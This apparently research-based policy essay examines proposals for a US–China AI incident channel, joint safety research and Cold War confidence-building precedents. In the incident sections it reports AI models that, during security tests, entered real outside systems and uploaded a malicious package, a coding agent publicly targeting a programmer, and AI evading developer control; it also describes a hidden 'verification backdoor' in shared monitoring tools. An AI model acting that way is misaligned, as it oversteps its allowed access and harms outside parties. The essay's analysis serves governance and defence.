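- *Protection of secrets.* The sender needs to know what it may leave out and what the receiver may do with the rest.
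- *Follow-up.* First reports are usually incomplete, so the two sides need a way to send corrections, ask questions and later review what went wrong.

By early December 2026 the governments had not published a full answer on any of the eight. Bessent came closest in November, when he described a way for either side to swiftly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. That implies that incidents must meet some threshold, that notice is urgent, and that each government answers for models built in its own country. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement specified who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert. The leaders' meeting in Shenzhen does not seem to have helped with the definition. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum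 Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump said he and Xi had discussed superintelligence, but they did not go into a specific definition. Officials may have settled more in private, and some details, such as authentication codes, should stay private.

The right design for an incident reporting system depends on its purpose. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) identifies seven choices designers face, including the system's policy goal, who sends and receives reports, and whether reporters can stay anonymous. If the goal is to help engineers learn from mistakes, the system needs many reports of small failures, some of them anonymous. Preventing a rival from mistaking an accident for an attack requires only a few reports, but they have to arrive quickly and come from a known official.

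### A standing dialogue around the channel

In September 2026 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a Washington think tank, proposed putting the channel inside a permanent body. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, gave it four functions:

1. develop shared definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents;
2. routinely share information about risks, incidents and each country's own rules;
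3. set procedures for notifying each other of incidents;
4. consult after an incident and review it.

The third function depends partly on the first, because a procedure needs agreed terms. The second can start immediately, because two regulators can explain their domestic rules to each other without a common vocabulary. The differences they find would help them write one.

Godek and Elmgren propose a coordinating group, led by appointed representatives, that would oversee several subgroups, each with its own lead agencies. The subgroups would include technical officials, company representatives and cybersecurity specialists, and would cover military and civilian AI. Godek and Elmgren would introduce the structure in phases. They modeled it on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese defense officials meet to discuss safety at sea. Existing defense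 channels would handle incidents involving military AI in the physical world, such as an uncrewed vessel colliding with a patrol boat.

Godek and Elmgren argue that Washington and Beijing can sustain this kind of dialogue if meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides gain from it. Their design is rather broad by that standard. Elmgren had also worked with Koh on a narrower version after the May summit. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* proposes a voluntary line that would carry only technical facts about incidents. Civilian agencies would run it, because Elmgren and Koh worry that military institutions are especially likely to break off contact during a political quarrel. Officials would also use the line for routine exchanges, so that it works when they need it.

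Elmgren and Koh suggest two US hosts, the State Department and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already has agreements to test leading American developers' models before release. Their Chinese counterparts could be the foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main AI regulator. However, the US Treasury has led the actual talks for Washington, so it is still unclear who would answer an emergency call.

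The two countries have written rules for a crisis line before. Drafters could start from the Department of Defense's *Military Crisis Notification Mechanism for Use of the Defense Telephone Link* (2015), but they would have to change the timing. Elmgren and Koh note that officials must give 48 hours' notice to set up a call on that link, which is far too slow for runaway software.

### Eight questions and ten real incidents

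Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, tried to work out a threshold. They began with 27 possible criteria from AI laws, incident databases and the rules for other dangers, such as epidemics and nuclear accidents. They kept eight, which an official would apply as a series of questions:

1. Did AI help to cause the event?
2. Have the parties excluded this kind of event, for example military use?
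3. Is it one of a few emergencies that justify escalation before anyone has confirmed harm?
4. Does it belong to a pattern of related events that officials should judge together?
5. What kind of harm did it cause, and how severe was it on a five-level scale?
6. Could it spread across borders, so that countries need to contain it together?
7. Did it cause irreversible harm beyond the country where it began?
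8. Was it a near miss that exposed a danger to other developers or countries?

The emergencies in the third question include expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, theft of the weights of a dangerous model, and an AI system that has evaded its developer's control. Gomez and Machado explain in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that these cannot wait, because there is little time to intervene and nobody can see the whole path from the first failure to the eventual harm.

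An incident can lead to escalation, which sets off an international response, to an alert, which offers information or help, or to no action. Gomez and colleagues applied the questions to ten documented incidents and then varied the details of each to see when the result would change:

| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| A Chinese-linked state group used an American coding model for espionage in several countries | Escalate |
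| Thousands of users made sexualized images of real people, including minors, with the Grok chatbot | Escalate |
| Large numbers of chatbot users showed signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking | Escalate |
| Russian military intelligence funded AI-written fake news | Escalate |
| A linked Russian network planted disinformation in AI training data | Escalate |
| A platform for AI agents left about 1.5 million access tokens exposed | Alert |
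| A coding agent publicly targeted a programmer who had rejected its work | Alert |
| Indian authorities disrupted an alleged ricin plot; nobody confirmed that AI was involved | No action |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to identify targets | No action |
| OpenAI allegedly did not alert authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | No action |

The exercise exposed several gaps in existing rules. Rules that require confirmed harm don't cover stolen model weights until someone has used them. Harms that build up over many events can't be caught by assessing each event separately. The Grok images, which users made at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour, are an example. Some legal thresholds are also too vague to apply quickly. An engineer on a night shift cannot easily decide whether an incident infringes EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

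Better rules would still have missed some cases. The Russian influence campaign, for example, left no trace in any developer's systems, and intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors found it. The test was also small, and Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might have judged some incidents differently.

The results are of limited use for a channel between two rivals. Elmgren and Koh would limit the channel to sudden events that endanger life or property and need an urgent, large-scale response, leaving out slow-moving problems and clearly hostile acts by states. Three of the five escalated cases were hostile acts by states or their agents, and one of those was linked to China, so an American notification would have amounted to an accusation. The other two built up over many users. By Elmgren and Koh's definition, probably none of the ten incidents would have required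 a call. Two careful groups of researchers can therefore disagree about at least half of the same ten events, even without a government's reasons to bargain.

Gomez and colleagues conclude that agreed definitions and access to data have to come before workable triggers. These are real preconditions, since goodwill would not supply either, but the whole channel does not have to wait for them. The two governments could start with the short list of emergencies, where most people would agree that a warning is due, and argue about the remaining categories while the channel is in use.

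### Who would tell the government?

The US government cannot warn a rival about an AI incident it does not know about. In most incidents, almost no one but the developer can see the early signs, and Gomez and colleagues point out that the developer also has the least incentive to report them. A notification system between governments therefore needs domestic laws that require companies to report.

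California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents". The law covers stolen weights and loss of control only if they lead to death or injury, though it also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer. New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives developers less time to report. In Europe, the AI Act covers deaths, serious harm to health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and violations of fundamental rights, and a voluntary Code of Practice adds deadlines. China's main reporting rules apply to cybersecurity incidents on networks, whether or not AI caused them.

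| Place | Who reports to whom | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| California | Frontier developers to the state's emergency services office | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York | Large frontier developers to a state office | 72 hours, from January 2027 |
| European Union | Developers that signed the Code to the EU's AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
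| China | Network operators to regulators | For more serious incidents, 1 hour for critical infrastructure and 4 hours for most others |

In the United States and Europe, the duty to report an incident falls on the company that built the AI, while in China it falls on the victim, with a much shorter deadline. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, the power company would have an hour to tell regulators. The agent's developer in California might have 15 days to tell the state, or no duty to report if nobody was hurt. California may forward reports to the federal government but does not have to. Beijing could therefore know about the break-in long before any American official could explain it.

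Conversely, if a Chinese model escaped and caused damage only abroad, China's network rules might not require anyone to tell Beijing. China is paying more attention to such emergencies, however. Elmgren and Koh note that its 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. They concede that domestic reporting is underdeveloped in both countries but would still start negotiating the channel, because that will take time too.

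None of these laws would cover everything a rival might want to know. As of April 2026, no binding AI rules anywhere required companies to report near misses, according to Gomez and colleagues.

### The nuclear accident convention of 1986

States have previously accepted a duty to warn each other of accidents. When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on April 26, 1986, the Soviet government did not tell its neighbors. It acknowledged the accident on the evening of April 28, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Within five months of the explosion, governments had negotiated the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident through the International Atomic Energy Agency. The United States and China both joined.

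The convention applies when an accident has released, or may release, radioactive material across a border. The state where it happens must notify countries that may be affected "forthwith", directly or through the agency. The first notice gives the nature of the accident, its time and its exact location. The state must then send whatever it knows about the cause, the likely course of events, the release, the weather and any protective measures, and keep this up to date. It must also answer requests for more information as far as it reasonably can. Every member names a point of contact, and the agency keeps its own open around the clock.

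The convention leaves much to the state's judgment. The duty to report covers only releases that "could be of radiological safety significance" to another country, but the convention doesn't say what radiation level would qualify. States must report "forthwith", which isn't defined in hours. Reporting an accident with a nuclear weapon is voluntary, and the convention sets no penalty for failing to report.

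These gaps show that governments can agree to warn each other without first agreeing on an exact threshold. The gaps made the agreement easier to sign but also easier to evade. AI negotiators could adopt its basic test, which depends on the danger to another country and not on how embarrassing the accident is at home. They could also adopt the rule that a first message may be incomplete.

The comparison has a serious weakness. Sweden could detect Soviet fallout with its own instruments, so the Soviet Union was unlikely to keep the accident secret for long. But a Chinese engineer who finds an intruder on a network may be unable to tell whether it is an AI agent, let alone whose.

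### When a security test reaches outside systems

In 2026, models from several American companies entered real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic described four cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. They discounted evidence that the systems they encountered were real, and one model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. EconoTimes reported that an OpenAI model entered restricted parts of an Australian government health statistics service in June, though OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

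When the models broke in, nobody who could have warned Beijing knew about it, so no warning was due. Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *США и Китай создадут канал связи по инцидентам с ИИ* (2026), an article in the Russian government's newspaper, says developers took some time to learn of incidents like these. *Incident reporting*, a proposal for a US–China system, would require a report within 48 hours of the incident itself, so the deadline could pass before anyone had noticed. It would make more sense to count the 48 hours from when the developer finds out.

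Even then, American officials might not have heard about the incidents. California's law probably did not require a report, since nobody was injured and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases. Unless a company chose to tell them, officials would have had nothing to pass on.

An official who did hear about the incident would have to decide whether it qualified. Under the criteria of Gomez and colleagues, AI was clearly a cause and the tests were not military operations. It is harder to say whether the models had evaded their developers' control. They acted where nobody intended them to, which suggests that they had. But they were also carrying out tasks people had given them, on a connection people had left open, and staff could presumably have stopped them once they noticed. If the models had evaded control, the incident calls for immediate escalation. Otherwise, the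 limited harm points to an alert about a near miss, especially since several companies had similar failures within a few months. Elmgren and Koh's definition would probably not require an urgent call at all.

Whether to warn Beijing depends on where the damage could spread. In the case of the health statistics service, Australia's government needed to know. American officials could have told their Chinese counterparts at the next routine meeting, as a lesson about testing. The malicious package was more urgent because programmers in China might have downloaded it, so a warning should have gone out within hours of its discovery.

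The first message could have been short. It would say that an American company's model had published a harmful package during a test, that the test had stopped, and that no US agency had ordered the upload. It would give the package's name and version so that Chinese engineers could find and remove it, and promise an update the next day. It would not need to name the model or describe the test. The update could say whether the repository had removed the package and how many people had downloaded it. A later review could explain the configuration error.

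If a model had instead entered a Chinese bank's systems, officials in Washington would have needed to call Beijing as soon as they knew, even without a full explanation. The bank might have had only an hour to report the intrusion to its regulators, and Chinese officials would have begun looking for a culprit.

### Exposure, silence and false alarms

An incident report can reveal a developer's capabilities or weaknesses to a rival. *Incident reporting* proposes that each summary describe the failure, its impact, whether it is contained and what will happen next, and include a model card, which is the developer's description of the model and its abilities. The card may reveal nothing new about a model already on sale, but for an unreleased model it could show a rival how far ahead the company is. The description of the failure could also point to a flaw that engineers have not yet fixed. The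 first message should therefore contain only what the other side needs to protect itself, with the rest sent after the flaw is fixed. In the 2026 cases, the companies later disclosed the incidents publicly, so they would have lost little beyond some lead time by giving a private warning.

Chinese officials might also fear that a report, like a chip registry, would help Washington trace smuggled chips. *Incident reporting* recommends a voluntary, confidential and non-punitive system because the two countries distrust each other. For the system to be non-punitive in practice, its rules would have to stop either government from using a report as grounds for sanctions.

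The objection that states will stay silent is harder to answer. Neither government has to use a voluntary channel, and Beijing has left American crisis calls unanswered before. According to Elmgren and Koh, China has also sought concessions for joining earlier mechanisms. They think the best safeguard is for both governments to fear the same incidents about equally. A government also has a selfish reason to call when the other side is likely to find out anyway and might assume the worst. That reason is much stronger when an agent has broken into a foreign bank than when it has escaped inside a company's own network. So the channel will probably work better for accidents that cross a border than for domestic near misses, although near misses would give the earliest warning.

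Silence will also be hard to interpret. If the United States receives no reports for a year, China may have had no serious incidents, its officials may not have heard about those that occurred, or they may have decided not to report them. Each side could regularly confirm that it had nothing to report. This would help a little, because a confirmation that later proved false would reveal more than a failure to report.

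False alarms happen partly because early warnings rest on less evidence. In the ricin case, officials could have announced an AI-assisted weapons plot before anyone had established that AI was involved. Gomez and colleagues deal with this by recording how confident officials are that AI was a cause. A first message could likewise mark each claim as suspected or confirmed. Separate levels for alerts and emergencies would also help, because officials who get an urgent call about every near miss will eventually stop treating the calls as urgent.

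A deliberate lie is more dangerous. A government could attack its rival's networks and then call to say that an AI agent had escaped. Authentication would prove who was calling but not that the story was true. Elmgren and Koh would keep disputes over attribution off the channel, but Beijing would first want to know whether anyone had ordered the attack. The caller could make its denial more believable by sharing what the other side needs to stop the agent, such as the addresses it is using and the accounts it has taken over. An attacker would be reluctant to share this information during the attack, but would lose little by sharing it after getting what it wanted.

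## Which AI safety research can rivals share?

In a joint research project, American and Chinese specialists would work on the same problem for months, long enough to judge how seriously the other side takes it. An incident call, by comparison, lasts minutes, and the caller may be lying. Joint research could also produce a tool both governments need, such as a meter each trusts to check the other's data centers. States are more likely to trust and use a verification tool they helped to develop, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025).

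Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorized nuclear detonations. Bucknall and colleagues note that these early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets.

AI safety research is often hard to separate from the technology it is meant to control. One common safety technique trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, which also makes the model more useful. If American researchers taught Chinese colleagues a better version of this technique, they might help China build stronger models. Foreign research ventures in China have had wide effects before. In 2015 a team at Microsoft Research Asia, the American company's laboratory in China, introduced deep residual networks, a design that greatly advanced AI methods.

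### Four risks in four fields

Governments and universities already screen research with foreign partners, for example by checking names against sanctions lists. But few of these checks consider what is particular to a technology. Bucknall and colleagues therefore propose four questions about AI safety projects:

- Would the work advance the most capable AI systems anywhere in the world?
- Would it help a rival catch up with the leader?
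- Would it expose other secrets, such as weak points in a power grid?
- Would it give someone an opening to do harm, for example by planting a flaw in a shared system?

They applied the questions to four fields:

| Field | Advances AI generally | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes secrets | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
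| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

*Protocols* are written standards and procedures. They carry little risk because they mostly record what everyone already knows. One candidate is a common definition of an AI incident, which the incident channel needs anyway. Another is a standard for protecting model weights, which could specify how an outsider confirms the protection is adequate without revealing any company's defenses. Siddiqui and colleagues found that documents from both countries already treat the theft of weights as a problem. The main danger is political, since governments and companies sometimes use standards bodies to favor their own industries.

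*Verification* is nearly as safe to share, because it confirms claims about a system without improving it. Nobody learns how to train a better model from a method for proving how much computation a training run used. The risks come from access to hardware and facilities. Researchers who design a check built into a chip may need to know the chip in detail, and inspectors may learn how a data center protects itself.

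*Evaluations* are tests of what a model can do and how safely it behaves. Discussing them can reveal specialist biological knowledge, as Singer warned. Developers can also improve their products with the techniques testers use to draw out a model's full ability. For instance, telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their systems.

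*Infrastructure* means shared software and computers. Software for running tests is fairly harmless, but a shared cluster of chips could train a dangerous model as easily as it could run a safety experiment. The partners would be more likely to notice misuse on a machine they all used, though. A cluster open to Chinese companies would also be hard to reconcile with the US rule of November 2026 on renting them computing power.

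Bucknall and colleagues conclude that protocols and verification are the most suitable fields for cooperation, though they don't think rivals should avoid the other two. They rated the fields using their own judgment, informed by published examples and theories of cooperation between states. They ran no experiments and did not try to weigh each field's benefits.

They also seem to apply the test unevenly. They rate protocols as a minimal risk for secrets partly because negotiators could leave out sensitive subjects. Bucknall and colleagues point out that testers could do the same by checking only whether models give false or biased answers, but they still rate evaluations as a moderate risk. By the same reasoning, a detailed protocol for biological weapons tests would be riskier than its rating in the table. Governments would do better to ask the four questions about each project than to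 rely on a rating for a whole field.

Leaving out the benefits matters too. Tests for bias are easy to share, but they would tell officials little about a runaway agent.

### Five ways to work on the same test

The form of cooperation affects the risk as much as the subject does. Suppose both countries want to know whether an AI agent can copy itself to another computer without permission. Their researchers could work on this in five ways, each generally exposing more than the last.

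Rival states could start by discussing published methods. Two software frameworks for testing models, Inspect from Britain's AI Safety Institute and Project Moonshot from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, could make the discussion concrete. Neither side would have to reveal anything new, but officials could learn which dangers the other side tests for.

Next, they could agree on what their terms mean. For example, they would have to decide whether a model fails if it writes a program to copy itself but never runs it. The Tsinghua–Brookings reports on terminology are this kind of work. The two governments would also have some basis for a common test, since Siddiqui and colleagues found official calls for standardized evaluations in both countries.

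In parallel testing, each country would run the same test on its own models and exchange the results. Neither would see the other's models, so each would have to trust the other's scores. A government could test a model weaker than its best, or a developer could train a model on the questions beforehand. Even honest scores might differ because one country's testers were better at drawing out a model's abilities. Both teams could check for this by first testing the same open-weight model. If their scores matched, a later difference would be more likely to come from the models.

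If the United States and China tested each other's released models, they would need to trust each other less, but American testers would have easier access. They can download China's open-weight models without permission, while Chinese testers would have to query closed American models through the companies' services, and officials in Washington might suspect them of distilling the models. Competing companies are also wary of such arrangements. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #82* that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier this year to stress-test each other's public models.

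Better testing environments could help. Bucknall and colleagues cite early trials of secure systems that keep test data private, so a developer could not train on the questions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also includes secure infrastructure for evaluations among its topics, along with ways to assess the risk of losing control of AI.

Finally, the two countries could build verification tools together. Bucknall and colleagues rate verification as safer to cooperate on than evaluations, but that rating covers the whole field, and the risk depends on the project. Reading each other's papers on power meters exposes almost nothing, while designing a meter for a working data center could expose a good deal about the site.

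### A hidden flaw in a shared tool

One partner could deliberately put a flaw in a jointly built tool. Bucknall and colleagues call this a "verification backdoor", because it would let a state appear to comply while it cheated. An engineer might write a meter's software to ignore training whenever the power use followed a certain rhythm. The meter would pass every ordinary test. Years later, the engineer's government could train a forbidden model using that rhythm, and the other side would trust the false reading more because its own experts had helped build the meter.

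Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open, with published code and large rewards for anyone who finds a flaw. Outside experts could then look for mistakes that both teams missed. But an intelligence service that found a flaw might keep it for later use, and published code does not prove that the device in the data center runs that code or contains only the parts in the design.

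Independent checks on the equipment would help with that. Each country could build its own meter from the published design and install it beside the other's. A disagreement between the two would reveal a problem. Inspectors could also choose devices at random and take them apart. Neither method would catch a flaw in the shared design, so each country would need a separate team, uninvolved in the design, whose only job was to defeat it. Bucknall and colleagues also suggest backing up checks on computing with a different kind of evidence, such as spot checks of chip shipments.

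### What scientists and governments have done

The best-known meetings between Chinese and Western AI scientists are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, or IDAIS. IDAIS lists four, each of which produced a statement:

| Meeting | Main message |
|---|---|
| Oxford, 2023 | Governments should act together on AI risks |
| Beijing, 2024 | Developers should not cross certain red lines |
| Venice, 2024 | AI safety is a "global public good" that needs cooperation |
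| Shanghai, July 2025 | Countries should cooperate against the risk of misaligned AI |

The red lines from Beijing include AI that copies itself without permission or deceives regulators. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from Venice, called for independent research on verification, emergency planning and a "Safety Assurance Framework". Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* explains that under this framework, developers would have to show their own country's authorities that their systems would not cross such lines. Each government would therefore check its own companies, which is much easier to accept than foreign inspection.

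These statements show that leading scientists in both countries can agree on what is dangerous, but the statements are not joint experiments and do not commit any government. Larger groups have produced similar documents. The first Singapore Consensus, in 2025, set out research priorities shared by more than 100 experts from 11 countries, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*. Bucknall and colleagues count the United States and China among the 30 countries that worked on a 2024 scientific report on AI safety. For the latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 countries nominated members of the advisory panel.

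Governments have also tested models together. In 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release, and an international network of such institutes ran a pilot exercise using the testing tools Inspect and Moonshot. China was not a founding member of that network, and it is unclear whether Chinese testers have joined any later exercise. Inviting them would raise a practical problem, because China's nearest counterpart is a network of institutes that doesn't test models itself.

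Bessent said in November that he expected an exchange of testing practices. This would be much more limited than joint testing and could involve only discussing published methods. AsiaOne's report of his remarks after the Shenzhen summit did not mention an exchange, and neither government has announced that one took place.

### A role for American national laboratories

Official exchanges need a host with technical staff. In *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Camp and Bachman (2025) suggest using the US national laboratories. Their paper comes from Sandia National Laboratories, which works for the agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons.

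Camp and Bachman counted at least eight Track 1.5 or Track 2 dialogues on AI between the two countries since 2022. Most of the participants came from foreign policy or the military, which helped build contacts but left too few people who could identify and solve technical problems. Camp and Bachman would add scientists and company engineers, and think that giving industry a leading role might ease fears that the talks would produce rules that slow innovation.

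Camp and Bachman propose that Sandia's Cooperative Monitoring Center find topics, invite participants and run the meetings "as a neutral third party." The center has worked on treaty monitoring and confidence-building measures since 1994, including with Russian scientists. Its staff would probably be good at judging which technical details are safe to discuss. But Camp and Bachman are recommending their own institution, and Chinese officials are unlikely to see an American nuclear weapons laboratory as neutral. They might accept it as a co-host with a Chinese institute. Singapore, which has already brought researchers together on these questions, might be an easier host for both sides to accept.

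### Has joint research changed what governments do?

There is little direct evidence that it has. Camp and Bachman believe unofficial dialogues prepared the way for official ones by giving both sides common concepts and a list of priorities. The timing fits, since the Tsinghua–Brookings talks began years before the official ones. But Camp and Bachman describe the results of the official talks as "modest" and consider the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons the most important of these. Both governments may have wanted that statement anyway, as MacCarthy and Schonander argue. The earlier meetings were also mostly discussions, so they provide little evidence about the effect of joint research.

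Ordinary scientific cooperation gives some reason to doubt that joint research improves relations between rivals. American AI safety researchers have worked with researchers in China more often than with those in any other foreign country since 2017, although most of their papers have no foreign co-author. Over roughly the same period, the US government introduced controls on chip exports to China and expanded them several times. Joint papers did not prevent this, though relations might have been worse without them.

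Governments also seem less interested in safety than the experts who advise them. Organizers of an international AI meeting in summer 2026 collected more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Most groups ranked safety first, but governments ranked building countries' AI capacity first, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

Better evidence would be a change in official practice traceable to shared work. For example, if the exchange Bessent described goes ahead, one country's testing agency might adopt a test it learned from the other country, or tell developers to fix a weakness that the other country's testers found.

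## Did earlier trust-building steps lead to agreements?

In one clear case from the Cold War, joint technical work changed what governments did. American and Soviet scientists measured each other's nuclear explosions in 1988, and two years later a treaty signed in 1974 finally entered into force. In most other cases, the link between a small step and a larger agreement is weaker than the order of events suggests.

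When an agreement follows a trust-building step, there are at least three possible explanations. The step may have built trust, which made leaders more willing to sign. Relations may have improved for some other reason, leading to both the step and the agreement. Or the step may have solved a technical problem that was blocking an agreement, whatever the two sides thought of each other. Dates and treaty texts help distinguish these explanations. A step first used after the agreement can't have built the trust that led to it. If a step solved a technical problem, the treaty's text should reflect that.

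It is still hard to be sure that these steps led to agreements. *The Preconditions of Confidence-Building* (Fisher, 1998) reviewed Europe's Cold War confidence-building measures and found that nobody had clearly established that they caused the change in East–West relations.

### The 1963 hotline and the test ban

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between President John Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sometimes took many hours to arrive. The United States proposed a direct line that December, and the two countries signed an agreement to set it up on June 20, 1963. It was their first bilateral arms control agreement, according to *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020). Less than seven weeks later, on August 5, they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

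The hotline did not start working until August 30, so no message sent over it can have helped the treaty's negotiators. At most, the talks about the line had shown that the two governments could agree on something.

The history of the negotiations in the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space* does not mention the hotline. Governments had argued about a test ban for eight years, mainly over underground explosions, which could be mistaken for earthquakes. The Soviet Union would accept no more than three inspections a year, and the United States wanted at least seven. On July 2, 1963, Khrushchev proposed leaving out underground tests, so that the ban would cover only places where each side could already detect the other's explosions. Negotiators finished the treaty within ten days of meeting.

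The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union avoided the problem of verifying underground nuclear tests by leaving them out of the 1963 test ban treaty. Khrushchev had rejected a similar offer the year before, and the Cuban missile crisis is probably what changed his mind. The crisis also made the hotline attractive, after an attempt to propose one in 1958 had failed. The fear both sides felt during the crisis therefore explains the treaty better than the hotline does.

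The line's later record is mixed. Washington and Moscow exchanged twenty messages on it during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, though neither had used it in the tense weeks before the war. President Lyndon Johnson used it to assure the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the United States was trying to restrain Israel. Kosygin used it to warn of a clash that could end in "a grave catastrophe," and Johnson responded by moving a fleet toward Syria. In 1971 Henry Kissinger used the line to keep up pressure on Moscow during the war between India and Pakistan. President Jimmy Carter said he sent his toughest message over it, about the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

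Thomas Schelling, the strategist who had argued most persistently for the hotline, was disappointed that it had led to few further measures for calming crises, according to a 1984 remark quoted by Miller. Three years later, the two countries agreed to open nuclear risk reduction centers in Washington and Moscow, staffed around the clock. Later treaties made use of these centers. The U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes* shows that the new rules for nuclear explosions that took effect in 1990 required the two governments to send their notices through them. The centers saved negotiators from having to create another channel, but negotiators did not need them to agree on the limits.

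### The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea

In the late 1960s, American and Soviet warships bumped into each other and their aircraft made threatening passes. The United States proposed talks in March 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. The resulting agreement requires crews to keep a safe distance, use agreed signals and avoid simulated attacks, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The two countries signed it in Moscow on May 25, 1972. The next day, President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed their countries' first limits on nuclear missiles.

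One day is too short for the naval rules to have built any trust. The missile talks had also begun in the late 1960s, as the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I (SALT I) Signed* notes, so the two negotiations ran at the same time and ended at the same summit. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute suggests that a larger agreement, the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, may have helped the naval one. Nixon's early push to ratify that treaty showed Moscow that he was serious about better relations, and the naval proposal left over from Johnson's presidency then succeeded.

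The naval agreement did serve its own purpose, and it kept working when relations worsened. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States counted eight Soviet violations around one American ship, the *Harlan County*. Winkler (2022) describes in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* how American officials considered postponing the annual review meeting in Moscow. A Pentagon legal adviser objected that the Soviets might then declare the agreement broken, and that the meeting was the proper place to complain. The delegation went to Moscow in May but declined the lavish social program.

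John Lehman, the US Navy secretary, said in 1983 that certain kinds of Soviet harassment had stopped after Americans raised them at these reviews. The US Navy had also changed how its aircraft approached Soviet bombers. In 1985 he said that incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. He was praising his own service's agreement, but the changes in procedure are specific enough to be believable.

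Yuan Zhang, a Chinese historian who spoke at the Wilson Center, argued that the agreement changed the form of the two countries' confrontation without easing the tension.

### From Helsinki to the missile treaty

The European measures took longer and left more time for trust to develop. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, 35 states agreed on mostly voluntary steps, such as inviting observers to military exercises. The Stockholm accord of 1986 made inspections mandatory and required a yearly calendar of exercises. In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which allowed much more intrusive inspections.

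These steps built on one another. Krepon (1998), in *Conflict Avoidance, Confidence-Building, and Peacemaking*, calls the acceptance at Stockholm of mandatory inspections one of the most important breakthroughs in US–Soviet relations. Once Moscow had let foreign officers inspect an exercise, it was harder to argue that foreigners could never inspect a missile base. According to Fisher, the Stockholm talks were also useful because they were the only East–West arms control talks still going after negotiations on nuclear missiles collapsed in late 1983.

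But other causes affected the whole sequence. Fisher points out that the Helsinki measures followed agreements in the early 1970s that resolved some of the largest political disputes by settling the status of Berlin and recognizing postwar borders. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, before both the Stockholm accord and the missile treaty. The missile talks had started before the Stockholm conference, and a Soviet leader who wanted both agreements could probably have accepted inspections under either one first.

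There is also little sign that the measures convinced the two alliances of each other's good intentions. *The challenges and contradictions in European confidence- and security-building* (2024) finds that military exercises remained a source of conflict between NATO and the Soviet Union despite the rules. If Stockholm helped the missile treaty, it probably did so by setting a precedent for inspection.

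### Measuring each other's nuclear tests

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Nixon and Brezhnev signed on July 3, 1974, capped underground nuclear weapons tests at 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield (explosive power) of the Hiroshima bomb. Both countries said they were keeping to the cap, but the US Senate took 16 years to approve the treaty. The dispute was about how to measure the tests' yields, as van der Vink and Paine (1993) explain in *The Politics of Verification*.

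Each country planned to check the other from abroad by recording seismic waves. Analysts then used a formula to estimate the yield:

*M* = *A* + *B* log *q* + *c*

Here *M* is the magnitude of the waves and *q* is the yield in kilotons. *A* and *B* come from past explosions of known yield, and *c* corrects for the rock under the test site. This correction caused most of the difficulty. Hot rock deep under Nevada weakens seismic waves, but the rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan does not, so a Soviet explosion looked larger than a Nevada explosion of the same yield. American scientists had known about the effect since the 1960s. When they applied the Nevada formula to an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska in 1965, it gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

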